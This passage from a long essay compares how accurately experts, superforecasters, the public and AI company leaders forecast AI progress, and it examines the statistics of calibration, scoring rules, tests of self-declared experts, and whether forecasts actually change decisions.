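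Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was an hour and a half. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Even if horizons doubled only every seven months after that, they would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of December, which is nearly twice the experts' median forecast and closer to the six hours Todd had predicted.

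### Self-selected forecasters

The 421 people who forecast AI progress in 2025 for the AI Digest, a website that runs yearly surveys, were closer on FrontierMath than LEAP's more eminent experts, although they made their forecasts several months earlier. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%. Most of the forecasters came from the site's newsletter and its followers on X. Of the 73% who said they had worked on or studied AI, four in five had five years' experience or less. Half of all 421 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

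Part of this success may come from a higher starting figure. OpenAI had reported 24% for o3, while LEAP showed its panelists Epoch AI's 19%. If the Digest's forecasters started from 24%, they predicted a rise of 0.75 in log-odds over about a year. LEAP's experts predicted a slightly faster rise, 0.65 over about eight months, so their lower forecast doesn't necessarily mean they expected slower progress.

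Epoch AI also compares the Digest forecasters' other medians with what happened:

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, 1 = human experts' level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
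| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

On Cybench, some forecasters had reasoned from the difficulty of the test and had not extended the trend in its scores. Others had thought that companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected AI to get close to a perfect score, as it usually does once scores on a test start rising quickly, but progress stopped before reaching that level.

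They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would move its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did so. Many had doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help. Even so, a 30% chance would have been high enough to justify the safeguard for the laboratory with the 20% threshold.

### Surveys of AI researchers and the mathematics surprise

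AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest surveys of people who publish at AI conferences. It pays respondents the same regardless of their accuracy. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys a year apart, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. These forecasts can't yet be checked, but a planner who adopted the first survey's median for outperforming humans could have been 13 years out of step with the same kind of researchers a year later. Confusing the two questions would lead to a larger error than using the older survey, since their median dates are 69 years apart even in the later one. Changes in wording can also move the answer by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the shift from 2060 to 2047.

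AI Impacts also asked more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 when AI would solve an unsolved problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. He reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He also reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

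A median of 2054 puts half the probability on earlier dates, so an early result doesn't refute it on its own. If a researcher with that median thought the problem was equally likely to be solved in any year it remained open, she would have given it about a 4.5% chance of being solved within two years, for a log score of −3.1. A decision-maker who acted only on probabilities above 5% would have ignored the possibility.

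LEAP's forecasters did somewhat better. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it above 81% and another quarter below 30%. For 2030, the median forecast was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

The rules for resolving LEAP's question make these forecasts harder to judge. A problem counts as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so, and its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Dan Mayland, interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, had read these rules and therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, both well above the medians.

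The Navier–Stokes solution came too late to satisfy the two-year rule by the end of 2027. If the question resolves no, the Brier penalty will be 0.0004 for Mayland's 2% forecast, which is almost perfect, and 0.81 for someone who foresaw the solution and said 90%. By Mayland's count, seven years passed between publication and recognition for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem mathematicians had solved before. A similar delay would make even the 2030 question resolve no. A decision-maker who cares about what AI can do should therefore read the rules before she uses either the forecasts or the scores. Todd calls his own estimate of 7% by December 2027 far too low, but it was probably too high if he was answering LEAP's question.

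Mayland's forecast for 2030 relied most on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution is validated, his timing will have been close, though a different company will have solved one first. Most of the panel seem to have missed or discounted the remark.

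### Todd's comparison

Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, compared several groups in October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. He thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he says, what they predicted would happen in six months took six to eighteen.

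Todd rated his own record above the average expert's. He had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and the actual score passed that a year early. Of the five formal forecasts he discusses, three had results that fell within his stated range or seem likely to, and the other two were too low. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 was probably too high, though he stated a wide range. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by then, but by Todd's count they had passed $100 billion in July. The AI 2027 scenario also underestimated revenue, though it predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures.

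His ranking fits the 2022 tournament better than it fits LEAP. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same medians on FrontierMath, the Millennium problems and time horizons. When the two groups do differ, experts usually expect more progress, and they were bound to look more accurate in a period when AI improved faster than almost everyone forecast. The gap between the groups has also narrowed. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked panelists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the difference.

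Todd's high ranking of company leaders relies on different evidence, because they mostly gave dates and slogans while the other groups gave probabilities on fixed questions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions and grades only one as correct, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses are Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's much older prediction about radiologists. The site picks the most prominent claims, so one in five isn't a fair estimate of how often leaders are right.

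These misses don't necessarily contradict Todd. If we read each of the five predictions as a 90% forecast, the average Brier penalty is 0.65, far worse than always saying 50%. A leader who is always six months too early would get every question with a deadline wrong, yet his dates might be closer than those of an expert who is always five years too late. A government that needs eighteen months to prepare would do better with the leader's dates, provided preparing six months early does little harm, but someone buying a safeguard for one particular year might do better with the expert's.

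### When forecasters expected too much

Forecasters have most clearly overestimated how much AI would help people in practice. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and specialists in economics and machine learning expected a cut of almost 40%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Even after finishing, the developers thought AI had made them faster.

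METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools. The new estimates suggested a speed-up, but METR considered them unreliable because some developers were no longer willing to do tasks without AI. The original result shows that forecasters in early 2025 overrated the practical value of AI tools, even though they tended to underrate the tools' test scores. It is poor evidence of how AI affects developers now.

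An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI, found a similar split in an earlier forecasting contest on Metaculus. Participants underestimated scores on tests of AI and overestimated computing power, measures of academic publishing and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The contest offered cash prizes, so carelessness is a less likely explanation for these errors.

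Revenue doesn't fit this pattern. Forecasters expected the three companies' revenue to double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold. Even the Digest's enthusiasts expected only about half of what the companies earned. The record supports correcting forecasts of test scores upwards, at least while progress continues at its recent pace. Forecasts of practical effects have had large errors in both directions, so it would be wrong to correct them all downwards.

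### Results that would settle the ranking

A year of slower progress than most people expect would test whether the forecasters who did well from 2024 to 2026 can predict when AI progress will speed up or slow down. FrontierMath can no longer provide such a test, because scores are already near the top. We would learn little about who forecasts AI best from another surprisingly fast year, because it would again favour anyone who habitually gives high numbers.

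The most useful questions are those on which the groups disagree. LEAP's panelists forecast when an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037. In May 2026, METR measured a horizon of just over three hours. If that horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The superforecasters would then be closest, although all three groups' median dates would be too late.

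Driverless taxis would test the experts' optimism about AI in the physical world. The median expert expected them to provide 7% of ride-hailing trips in the United States in 2027, up from about 0.3% in late 2024. The public's median forecast was 5% and the superforecasters' was 2%. The typical expert's middle range ran from 2.3% to 15%, and the typical superforecaster's from 1% to 4.2%. A result of 10% would clearly favour the experts and 1.5% the superforecasters, but 3% would settle little because it falls within both ranges. The result also depends on regulators and car factories, so it's better evidence of who can forecast the use of AI than of who can forecast its abilities.

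Some questions are much more informative if they resolve one way than the other. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and specialists gave 9%. If he does, the specialists will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only about 1.09 times the probability that the specialists gave it. It would take about 26 independent results like that to favour the superforecasters as strongly as a single affirmation would favour the specialists.

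A fair ranking would also need company leaders to give probabilities on the same questions and dates as everyone else, and would need to score the trend rules alongside them. The questions should cover capabilities that can advance separately, such as hacking, laboratory work and robotics. Otherwise one improvement in language models could decide every question, as may have happened in 2022.

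## What a track record shows when the true probabilities are never seen

Even a fair ranking only records who scored well, while a decision-maker wants to know who will help her next time. Forecasters can also score well through luck or by knowing how to pass the test. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can give a probability of rain every day and be sure of ending up well calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that journal editors repeatedly rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true".

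### Calibration without knowledge

Hart proves the result by imagining a game in which, each day, a rainmaker chooses the weather while a forecaster chooses her forecast. The rainmaker wants her to be as badly calibrated as possible. Suppose first that she knows his plan, which may include rolling dice. She can then round each day's chance of rain to the nearest 10%. On the days when she says 70%, the chance is between 65% and 75%. Over enough of those days, the share with rain should be within five points of that range, so her 70% forecasts are off by at most about ten points.

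In reality she doesn't know the plan. Having a good response to each plan doesn't usually mean that one response works against all of them. Hart compares this to concluding that one woman is the mother of all children because every child has a mother. But John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite game like this, a player who can secure a result against any plan she is told in advance can also secure it without being told, provided she can randomise. The forecaster therefore has a method that keeps her calibrated whatever the weather does.

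The method would fail without randomness. A rainmaker who could predict each forecast would make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast would be off by at least 50 points. Hart shows that, with randomness, 1,000 days are enough to reduce the expected error to ten points, and a finer calculation lowers the number of days to 760.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, prove that a forecaster who hears a rival's forecasts first can guarantee both good calibration and a better Brier score than the rival's. Cleo, the imaginary forecaster whose probabilities were all twenty points too high, had a Brier score of 0.19, of which 0.04 came from poor calibration. A listener with no knowledge of the subject could record how often events happen when Cleo says 90% and when she says 30%, forecast those frequencies instead, and eventually score about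 0.15. Beating an expert's score therefore doesn't show that the winner knew anything about the subject that the expert didn't.

Many tests besides calibration have the same problem. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a tester, Alice, and a self-declared expert, Bob. Bob gives Alice a theory that assigns a probability to every possible sequence of results, and her test passes or fails it once the results are in. Suppose she wants a true expert to have at least a 95% chance of passing, however the world works. If Bob knew the true probabilities, he could announce them and pass with that chance. By the argument Hart uses for rain, Bob can then pick theories at random in a way that gives him at least a 95% chance of passing whatever happens, even if he knows nothing. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) credits this result, for every test that ends in finite time,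 to work by Sandroni and by Olszewski and Sandroni. Olszewski, Sandroni and Eran Shmaya extended it to tests of unlimited length that use only the forecasts Bob makes as results come in.

These theorems make strong assumptions. Bob knows the test in advance, and Alice judges him alone, with a simple pass or fail. She also refuses to risk failing a true expert under any law of nature, even one she would find absurd. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) argues that only a tester extremely averse to ambiguity would insist on this. Olszewski and Sandroni found a test that Bob can't reliably cheat, but it requires him to say what he would forecast after events that never happen. Hardly anyone who forecasts AI has a theory complete enough to do that.

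Bob's made-up forecasts can pass a calibration test even when they are far from the true probabilities, so a chart of his calibration alone gives a decision-maker little evidence that he will help her. The theorems are not evidence that AI forecasters actually choose their forecasts at random.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can fail

Alice can do better by comparing Bob with someone else. In 2008, Al-Najjar and Weinstein proposed a test that multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened and compares the two products. Suppose one forecaster says 10% on every question and another says 30%. The ratio of the second forecaster's product to the first's triples each time an event happens and shrinks to about 78% of its previous value (0.7/0.9) each time one doesn't. If events happen 25% of the time, the ratio typically grows by about 9% a question, and if they happen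 10% of the time, it shrinks by about 11%. The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two forecasters' total log scores.

Stewart explains that Bob can't cheat this test when his rival is a true expert, because he would have to stay close to her forecasts without knowing what they will be. But if neither of them is informed, the test only finds the luckier or less ignorant one. It can also pick the wrong forecaster because of a small difference in a single forecast. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) gives a case in which two forecasters differ only on the first day. Suppose one gives the first event 99% and the other gives it 100%. If it happens, the second forecaster stays ahead for ever, even if 99% was exactly right.

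Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test checks each forecaster separately on every combination of forecasts. The two calibrated experts in the rain example both fail, because it never rains on the days when both say 1/3. As *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) points out, the test passes or fails each expert without ranking them. Comparing people by their decisions is harder than comparing them by their forecasts, because nobody sees what would have followed from the choices they didn't make. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) proves that a tester can still identify the better of two decision-makers, but only by accepting worse decisions during the test.

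Without a rival expert, Alice can use her own beliefs as the benchmark. In Stewart's test, Bob passes if his forecasts eventually give the results a higher probability than hers do and keep differing from hers by enough. Without the second condition, Bob could gamble until he got ahead and then copy her forever. By Alice's beliefs, a fake expert has no chance of passing in the long run. A true expert fails only if Alice quickly learns the true probabilities without him, and then she hardly needs him. But the test doesn't work for every set of beliefs. If Alice is sure that one of two theories is right and gives each a 50% chance, Bob can pick one and pass about half the time.

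Pomatto instead restricts the theories Bob may offer. Some restriction is necessary. Suppose, for example, that Bob passes if he gives the observed sequence of ten yes-or-no results a higher probability than some fixed benchmark does. There are 1,024 possible sequences. Bob picks one at random, declares it impossible and raises the probability of all the others. He then has a 99.9% chance of passing, because he fails only if the sequence he picked occurs.

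If Alice knows that every event has the same unknown probability, she can ban that trick. She can also invent a forecaster who starts with no idea of the probability and learns it from the results. His forecasts keep changing as he learns, unlike those of anyone who knows the probability, and a true expert will eventually outscore him. Pomatto proves that a set of permitted theories allows a useful test exactly when someone who is unsure which theory is right can make forecasts that differ sharply from those of every theory in the set. In that case, scoring the expert against an invented forecaster of this kind is the hardest test to cheat.

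For AI, it is hard to choose which theories to permit. Alice might allow only theories in which time horizons double at a constant rate, with some scatter around that trend. She would then reject the forecaster she would most want to hear, one who correctly foresaw that AI would speed up AI research.

### A test that limits the harm

A decision-maker may not need to know whether a forecaster is a fake if a fake can't hurt her. Echenique and Shmaya build a test on this idea in *You won't harm me if you fool me*. The decision-maker has her own theory of how events will unfold, and the forecaster offers her a new one. If the new theory is true, it is sure to pass the test. A false theory may also pass, but only where adopting it in place of her own would do her no substantial harm.

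The argument again depends on the ratio between two products of probabilities. As Stewart describes the result, a wrong theory can harm a patient decision-maker only if her own theory's probability for the results grows without limit relative to the new theory's. Suppose she sets a fixed limit instead, and fails the new theory as soon as her own has given the results 100 times as high a probability. If the new theory is true, the expected ratio never rises above 1, and the chance that she ever fails the theory is at most 1%. If a false theory passes, its total log score is at most 4.6 (the logarithm of 100) below hers, however many questions there were. Over a thousand questions, that is less than 0.005 per question.

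The protection comes only in the long run. Suppose a laboratory rightly believes that each of a series of dangers is 10% likely, and a fake expert says 30% every time. His theory typically fails the test after about 40 questions. If the laboratory uses each of his answers to decide whether to buy the safeguard that costs $20 million and prevents $100 million of damage, it loses an average of $10 million each time it follows him, or about $400 million before it catches him. It could wait for the test result before acting on his advice, but a laboratory with only five such decisions to make would never get a result.

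"No substantial harm" also means no harm as judged by the decision-maker's own theory. Recall the laboratory that believes a capability is 5% likely and hears a forecast of 22%, when the true probability is 15%. Over many questions like this, the forecast would almost certainly pass because it would score better than the laboratory's belief. Yet the laboratory would lose $5 million on average each time it followed the forecast. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because, under the laboratory's theory, a long run in which 15% of the capabilities appear is practically impossible.

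Echenique and Shmaya also consider a society whose members each test a new theory against their own. Under some versions of the test, the society rejects most theories, including true ones. Under others, the society as a whole accepts true theories and rejects false ones.

*At Least Do No Harm* (Sandroni, 2014) describes a contract that protects the decision-maker even if there will be only one result. It gives informed experts an incentive to report honestly and uninformed ones an incentive to repeat what she already believed. A simple bet shows how this is possible. Suppose she believes an event has a 10% chance, and she pays the expert the Brier penalty on her 10% minus the penalty on his forecast. If he repeats 10%, he gets nothing either way. If he says 30%, he gains 0.32 if the event happens and loses 0.08 if it doesn't. An expert with good reason to believe 30% expects to gain 0.04,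 while a cautious expert who knows nothing repeats 10% to avoid the risk. Unlike this bet, Sandroni's contract doesn't require her to know how the expert feels about risk.

But no contract can attract every expert and put off every fake. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, prove this and show how a contract can put off at least some fakes when expertise means knowing how to find things out. In a version of their example, an adviser receives $350, names the outcome they think is the less likely of two, and pays $800 if it occurs. Someone who thinks the outcomes are equally likely, and can't learn more, expects to lose $50. Someone who can run a pilot study that cuts the chance of paying from 1/2 to 3/8 expects to gain $50, minus the cost of the study. Such a contract could suit a laboratory hiring an outside evaluator to test its models, although a fake who felt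 sure which outcome would occur would still accept.

### How many questions it takes

The average difference between two Brier scores estimates the true gain from a forecast only over many questions. To see how many, suppose that on every question a decision-maker's prior is p = 0.10, the forecast is q = 0.30 and the true probability is r = 0.25. The forecast scores better by 0.32 when the event happens and worse by 0.08 when it doesn't, so the average gain is

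0.25 × 0.32 − 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.02.

The standard deviation on a single question is 0.4 × √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.173, almost nine times the expected gain of 0.02. Averaging over n independent questions divides the standard deviation by √n. The expected gain is then two standard errors above zero when n is (2 × 0.173/0.02)², or about 300 questions.

In general, if m is the midpoint between the prior and the forecast, the number of questions is

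n = 4r(1 − r)/(r − m)².

The distance between the two forecasts cancels out, so what matters is how far the truth is from their midpoint, here 20%.

| True probability | Average gain per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 0.008 | 1,716 |
| 25% | 0.02 | 300 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 84 |
| 40% | 0.08 | 24 |

Even with 300 questions, the observed gain has only about an even chance of exceeding two standard errors. With 20 questions, the worse forecast would score better 23% of the time and tie another 19%. The log score would still need about 184 questions in this case, instead of 300.

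AI forecasters seldom have as many as 300 questions. LEAP asks five or six a month, so it would take four or five years to ask that many, and many of them won't resolve until 2030 or later. The outcomes are also far from independent. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.01, even an unlimited number of questions carries no more information than 100 independent ones. A decade of questions about AI might not be enough to show that the forecast of 30% was better.

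The winner of a large tournament may also not be among its most accurate forecasters. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of 100 questions. With two contestants, a forecaster who was typically off by 10 percentage points beat one who was off by 15 about 78% of the time. But with 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 points, the winner was most likely to be around the hundredth most accurate, and the very best never won.

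This happens because the best forecasters all give nearly the same probabilities and get nearly the same score. Less accurate forecasters vary widely, and a few of them happen to err towards what occurred. If the true probability of every event is 50%, a perfect forecaster's total penalty over 100 questions is 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected penalty of 26, but also has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. In a large group of such forecasters, at least one usually will beat the perfect forecaster.

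Aldous found that a contest's winner was more likely to be among the best forecasters when even the best made large errors, as they probably do on AI. He assumed that contestants' errors are independent, but real contestants read the same evidence, so their errors are not. Repeated success is better evidence of skill than a single win. Aldous quotes a finding that superforecasters, chosen for their results in one year, stayed accurate over hundreds of questions in later years.

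### From next year to 2100

Many of the forecasts that matter most won't resolve in time to help anybody. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offered evidence on whether accuracy on short-term questions can show whom to believe about the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

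Forecasters who were accurate on short-run questions didn't lean towards either high or low estimates of long-run risk, so a government that decided to trust them would still not know which estimates to use. This doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions, because nobody knows which estimates for 2100 are right.

Noise in the scores may also have hidden a real relationship. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected skill and the rest was luck, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as about 0.2. The questions covered climate technology as well as AI. Accuracy on AI questions alone might be a better guide to who understands AI risk, but very few of those had resolved.

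### Scoring forecasters on one another's forecasts

Some researchers therefore score forecasters on how well they predict other people's forecasts, which can be checked within days. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such measures intersubjective. They favour reciprocal scoring, in which organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into two teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median forecast. Organisers can use it for questions about 2100 and even for questions with no checkable answer, such as which of two explanations is more insightful.

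If a forecaster expects the other team to study the question carefully and report what it believes, she has a reason to do the same, because her own best estimate is a good guide to theirs. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people can converge on without talking to each other. But this works only if each team expects the other to aim for accuracy. If everyone expects everyone else to say 50% to save effort, nobody gains by working harder. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want the rules to make such shortcuts, and outright collusion, impractical or unattractive.

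The experimental evidence is encouraging but limited. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, an ordinary proper scoring rule or a control group. On questions with checkable answers, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that people under reciprocal scoring spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those under the proper rule. But the participants were predicting the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters, not each other's, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether two teams might settle on the same low-effort answer.

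Reciprocal scoring rewards conformity most clearly when a forecaster knows something the others don't. Suppose an engineer has seen unpublished results and believes a capability is 60% likely to appear this year, but expects the other team to say 20%. If the penalty is the squared gap between her forecast and the other team's, she expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 60% and almost none for reporting 20%. She will therefore keep her information to herself, even though a decision-maker would want it. If the other team could find the same evidence by working hard, she would have a reason to report closer to 60%.

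Intersubjective scoring also cannot detect an error that everyone shares. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the Olympiad gold standard by July 2025. A forecaster who predicted they would say 2.3% would have earned a perfect intersubjective score, even though that figure turned out to be one of the tournament's worst forecasts of the event itself. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that such measures are imperfect substitutes for accuracy, and would trust them only where they reduce noise or bias or help to predict outcomes.

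The tournament's intersubjective results differ greatly from the near-zero correlations. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters in the top fifth at predicting others' forecasts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the bottom fifth, and that the figures among experts were 1.1% and 32%. It suggests that those who predicted others well may have understood their opponents' arguments best.

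Another explanation is that people often assume others think as they do, so those with typical views predict others better than those with unusual views. If most participants gave low estimates, those who gave high ones would tend to predict the others badly even if they understood every argument. The gap between 0.4% and 7% is therefore weak evidence that the lower figure is right, especially as the forecasters with the best record on real events did not lean towards it.

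### A question that readers took for a probability

LEAP's organisers also used other people's judgements to settle a question that had no objective answer. They described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress, and asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which the Forecasting Research Institute's report originally presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the panelists had forecast a share of votes, and the institute corrected the report.

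A panelist's probability of rapid progress can differ a lot from the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid". Suppose she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks 80% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% will even if it doesn't. She should then expect a share of 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. Another panelist might think rapid progress impossible but expect 24% of his colleagues to choose it anyway. Both would answer 24%. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The first panelist minimises her expected squared error by answering 24%, but her expected absolute error by answering 10%.

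A laboratory that would buy a safeguard if the chance of rapid progress exceeded 20% might have bought it because of the misreading. Some panelists probably misread the question too, so correcting the report doesn't fully recover what they believed. The organisers had a good reason for their wording, since they can count votes in 2030 but can't observe "rapid progress" directly. They could have asked panelists for both the probability of rapid progress, to learn what they believed, and a forecast of the vote, to score them.

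### Rewarding "I don't know"

For some questions about AI, the most useful answer may be that nobody can tell yet, but experts rarely benefit from saying so. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) models a decision-maker who consults an expert without knowing whether the expert is competent or whether anyone could know the answer to the question. A competent expert learns the answer if it can be known, and an incompetent one never does.

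In this model, checking the expert's predictions isn't enough to make him honest. An expert who doesn't know the answer looks uninformed whether he says "I don't know" or guesses wrong, but he looks informed if he guesses right. He therefore always does better by guessing, and so does a competent expert whose question is impossible to answer. These guesses can harm the decision-maker, who may then plan for a certainty that nobody has.

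Backus and Little find that a decision-maker can sometimes get honest answers by checking whether the question was answerable. Competent experts can recognise an impossible question and incompetent ones can't, so an expert who confidently answers one reveals his incompetence. She might ask other experts to do the checking, as in peer review. For example, a panel could judge whether the evidence in 2026 was good enough to support a forecast of AGI in a particular year, without waiting to see whether the forecast came true. A proper scoring rule also lets a forecaster admit ignorance by stating the base rate, but it doesn't restrain a company leader who names a year and is never scored.

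### What 2030 could show

The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. They cover the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, spending on computer research, the share of adults in the labour force in rich countries, and the share of American output from software and information services. The institute plans to check whether forecasters who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight, and whether those who are accurate over eight years have different views about long-term risk.

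If the leaders on the first 38 questions also lead in 2030, decision-makers will have some reason to treat short-run scores as a guide to longer-run accuracy. If the early leaders no longer lead, that would also count against weighting experts by their answers to questions that resolve within a month.

The catastrophes themselves will provide very little evidence about the forecasts by 2030. If the risk is spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, a 7% chance of extinction implies about a 0.7% chance by 2030, and a 0.4% chance implies about 0.04%. If humanity survives to 2030, the lower estimate will have given that outcome only 1.007 times the probability that the higher one did.

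Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest the more useful approach of finding early events that are much more likely if a long-run danger is coming and that don't all depend on the same cause. People who expect AI to transform the economy before it endangers anyone could use the labour-force and software questions this way. For the test to count, each person would have to say before 2030 how much a given result would change their estimate for 2100.

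## Whether forecasts change decisions

Accurate forecasts help only if somebody acts on them. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, an April 2026 essay, argues that this hardly ever happens. Its author had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction website, for about a year, and had made tens of thousands of dollars on a site where people bet real money. He would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful, so self-interest doesn't explain his view.

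### Nearly $100 million

The essay estimates that effective altruists have given nearly $100 million to forecasting. The movement's other projects have results that people can check, such as hundreds of millions of cage-free hens and about 200,000 lives saved from malaria. The author knows of hardly any case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about something donors care about. Funders sometimes defend risky grants by saying that one huge success can make up for many failures. He replies that these funders must then stop funding the bets that fail.

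He also argues that if forecasts were useful, donors would mostly pay for forecasts of important questions, but they have mostly paid for websites, software and contests. He compares forecasting to cryptocurrency, a tool whose enthusiasts go looking for problems it might solve. He thinks forecasting survives because it is fun. Someone who moves a market from 57% to 53% feels productive, even though few people would decide differently at 53% than at 57% and most of the questions don't matter.

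Several people who replied to the essay disputed the total. A member of the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, said it had never received the millions the essay attributed to it, and the author accepted the correction. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, granted $15.9 million through its forecasting fund in 2025 and has since closed the fund.

Whether anyone used the forecasts matters more than the exact total. Governments and donors are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy, and forecasts that made $10 billion of that spending 1% more effective would be worth $100 million. This calculation shows only that forecasts could be worth the money.

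### Influence that outsiders cannot inspect

Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that the institute's work has informed AI companies' policies on when to tighten safeguards, and that the institute has advised senior US national security officials. He can't publish most of the details. He also says that forecasts shape public debate and career choices, and that reports for policymakers often cite the institute's research.

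Rosenberg's clearest public example is about tests of AI. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years. According to Rosenberg, this helped persuade Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better tests, and the funder's public announcement cites the tournament. The tournament's forecasts of test scores were mostly too low, but high enough to show that the existing tests would soon be useless.

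The confidential cases are harder to assess. A company might have consulted forecasters and then done what it had already planned. It might also have followed their advice and done worse, since most forecasters have underestimated AI progress on tests. Outsiders can't tell whether the forecasts improved a decision without knowing what the company would have done otherwise. Rosenberg is right that think tanks have the same difficulty showing their effects, but a reader could just as reasonably respond by doubting think tanks as by trusting forecasters.

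He criticizes his own field. He has been underwhelmed by how well typical experts and superforecasters predict AI capabilities, and would like to tell decision-makers which experts to trust. He wants more detailed research behind the numbers, and conditional forecasts that fit the choices decision-makers face. He says he is uncertain whether forecasting research will have enough impact.

A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their donations, gave a different defence in the same discussion. He had investigated a grant to set up a forecasting group at a think tank. Almost everyone he interviewed thought the forecasts mattered less than the work of producing them, which forces people to ask precise questions and find out where they disagree. If they are right, funders should care less about accuracy. He knew of no important institution that would act differently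 on a 63% forecast than on a 65% one.

### What a bare probability leaves out

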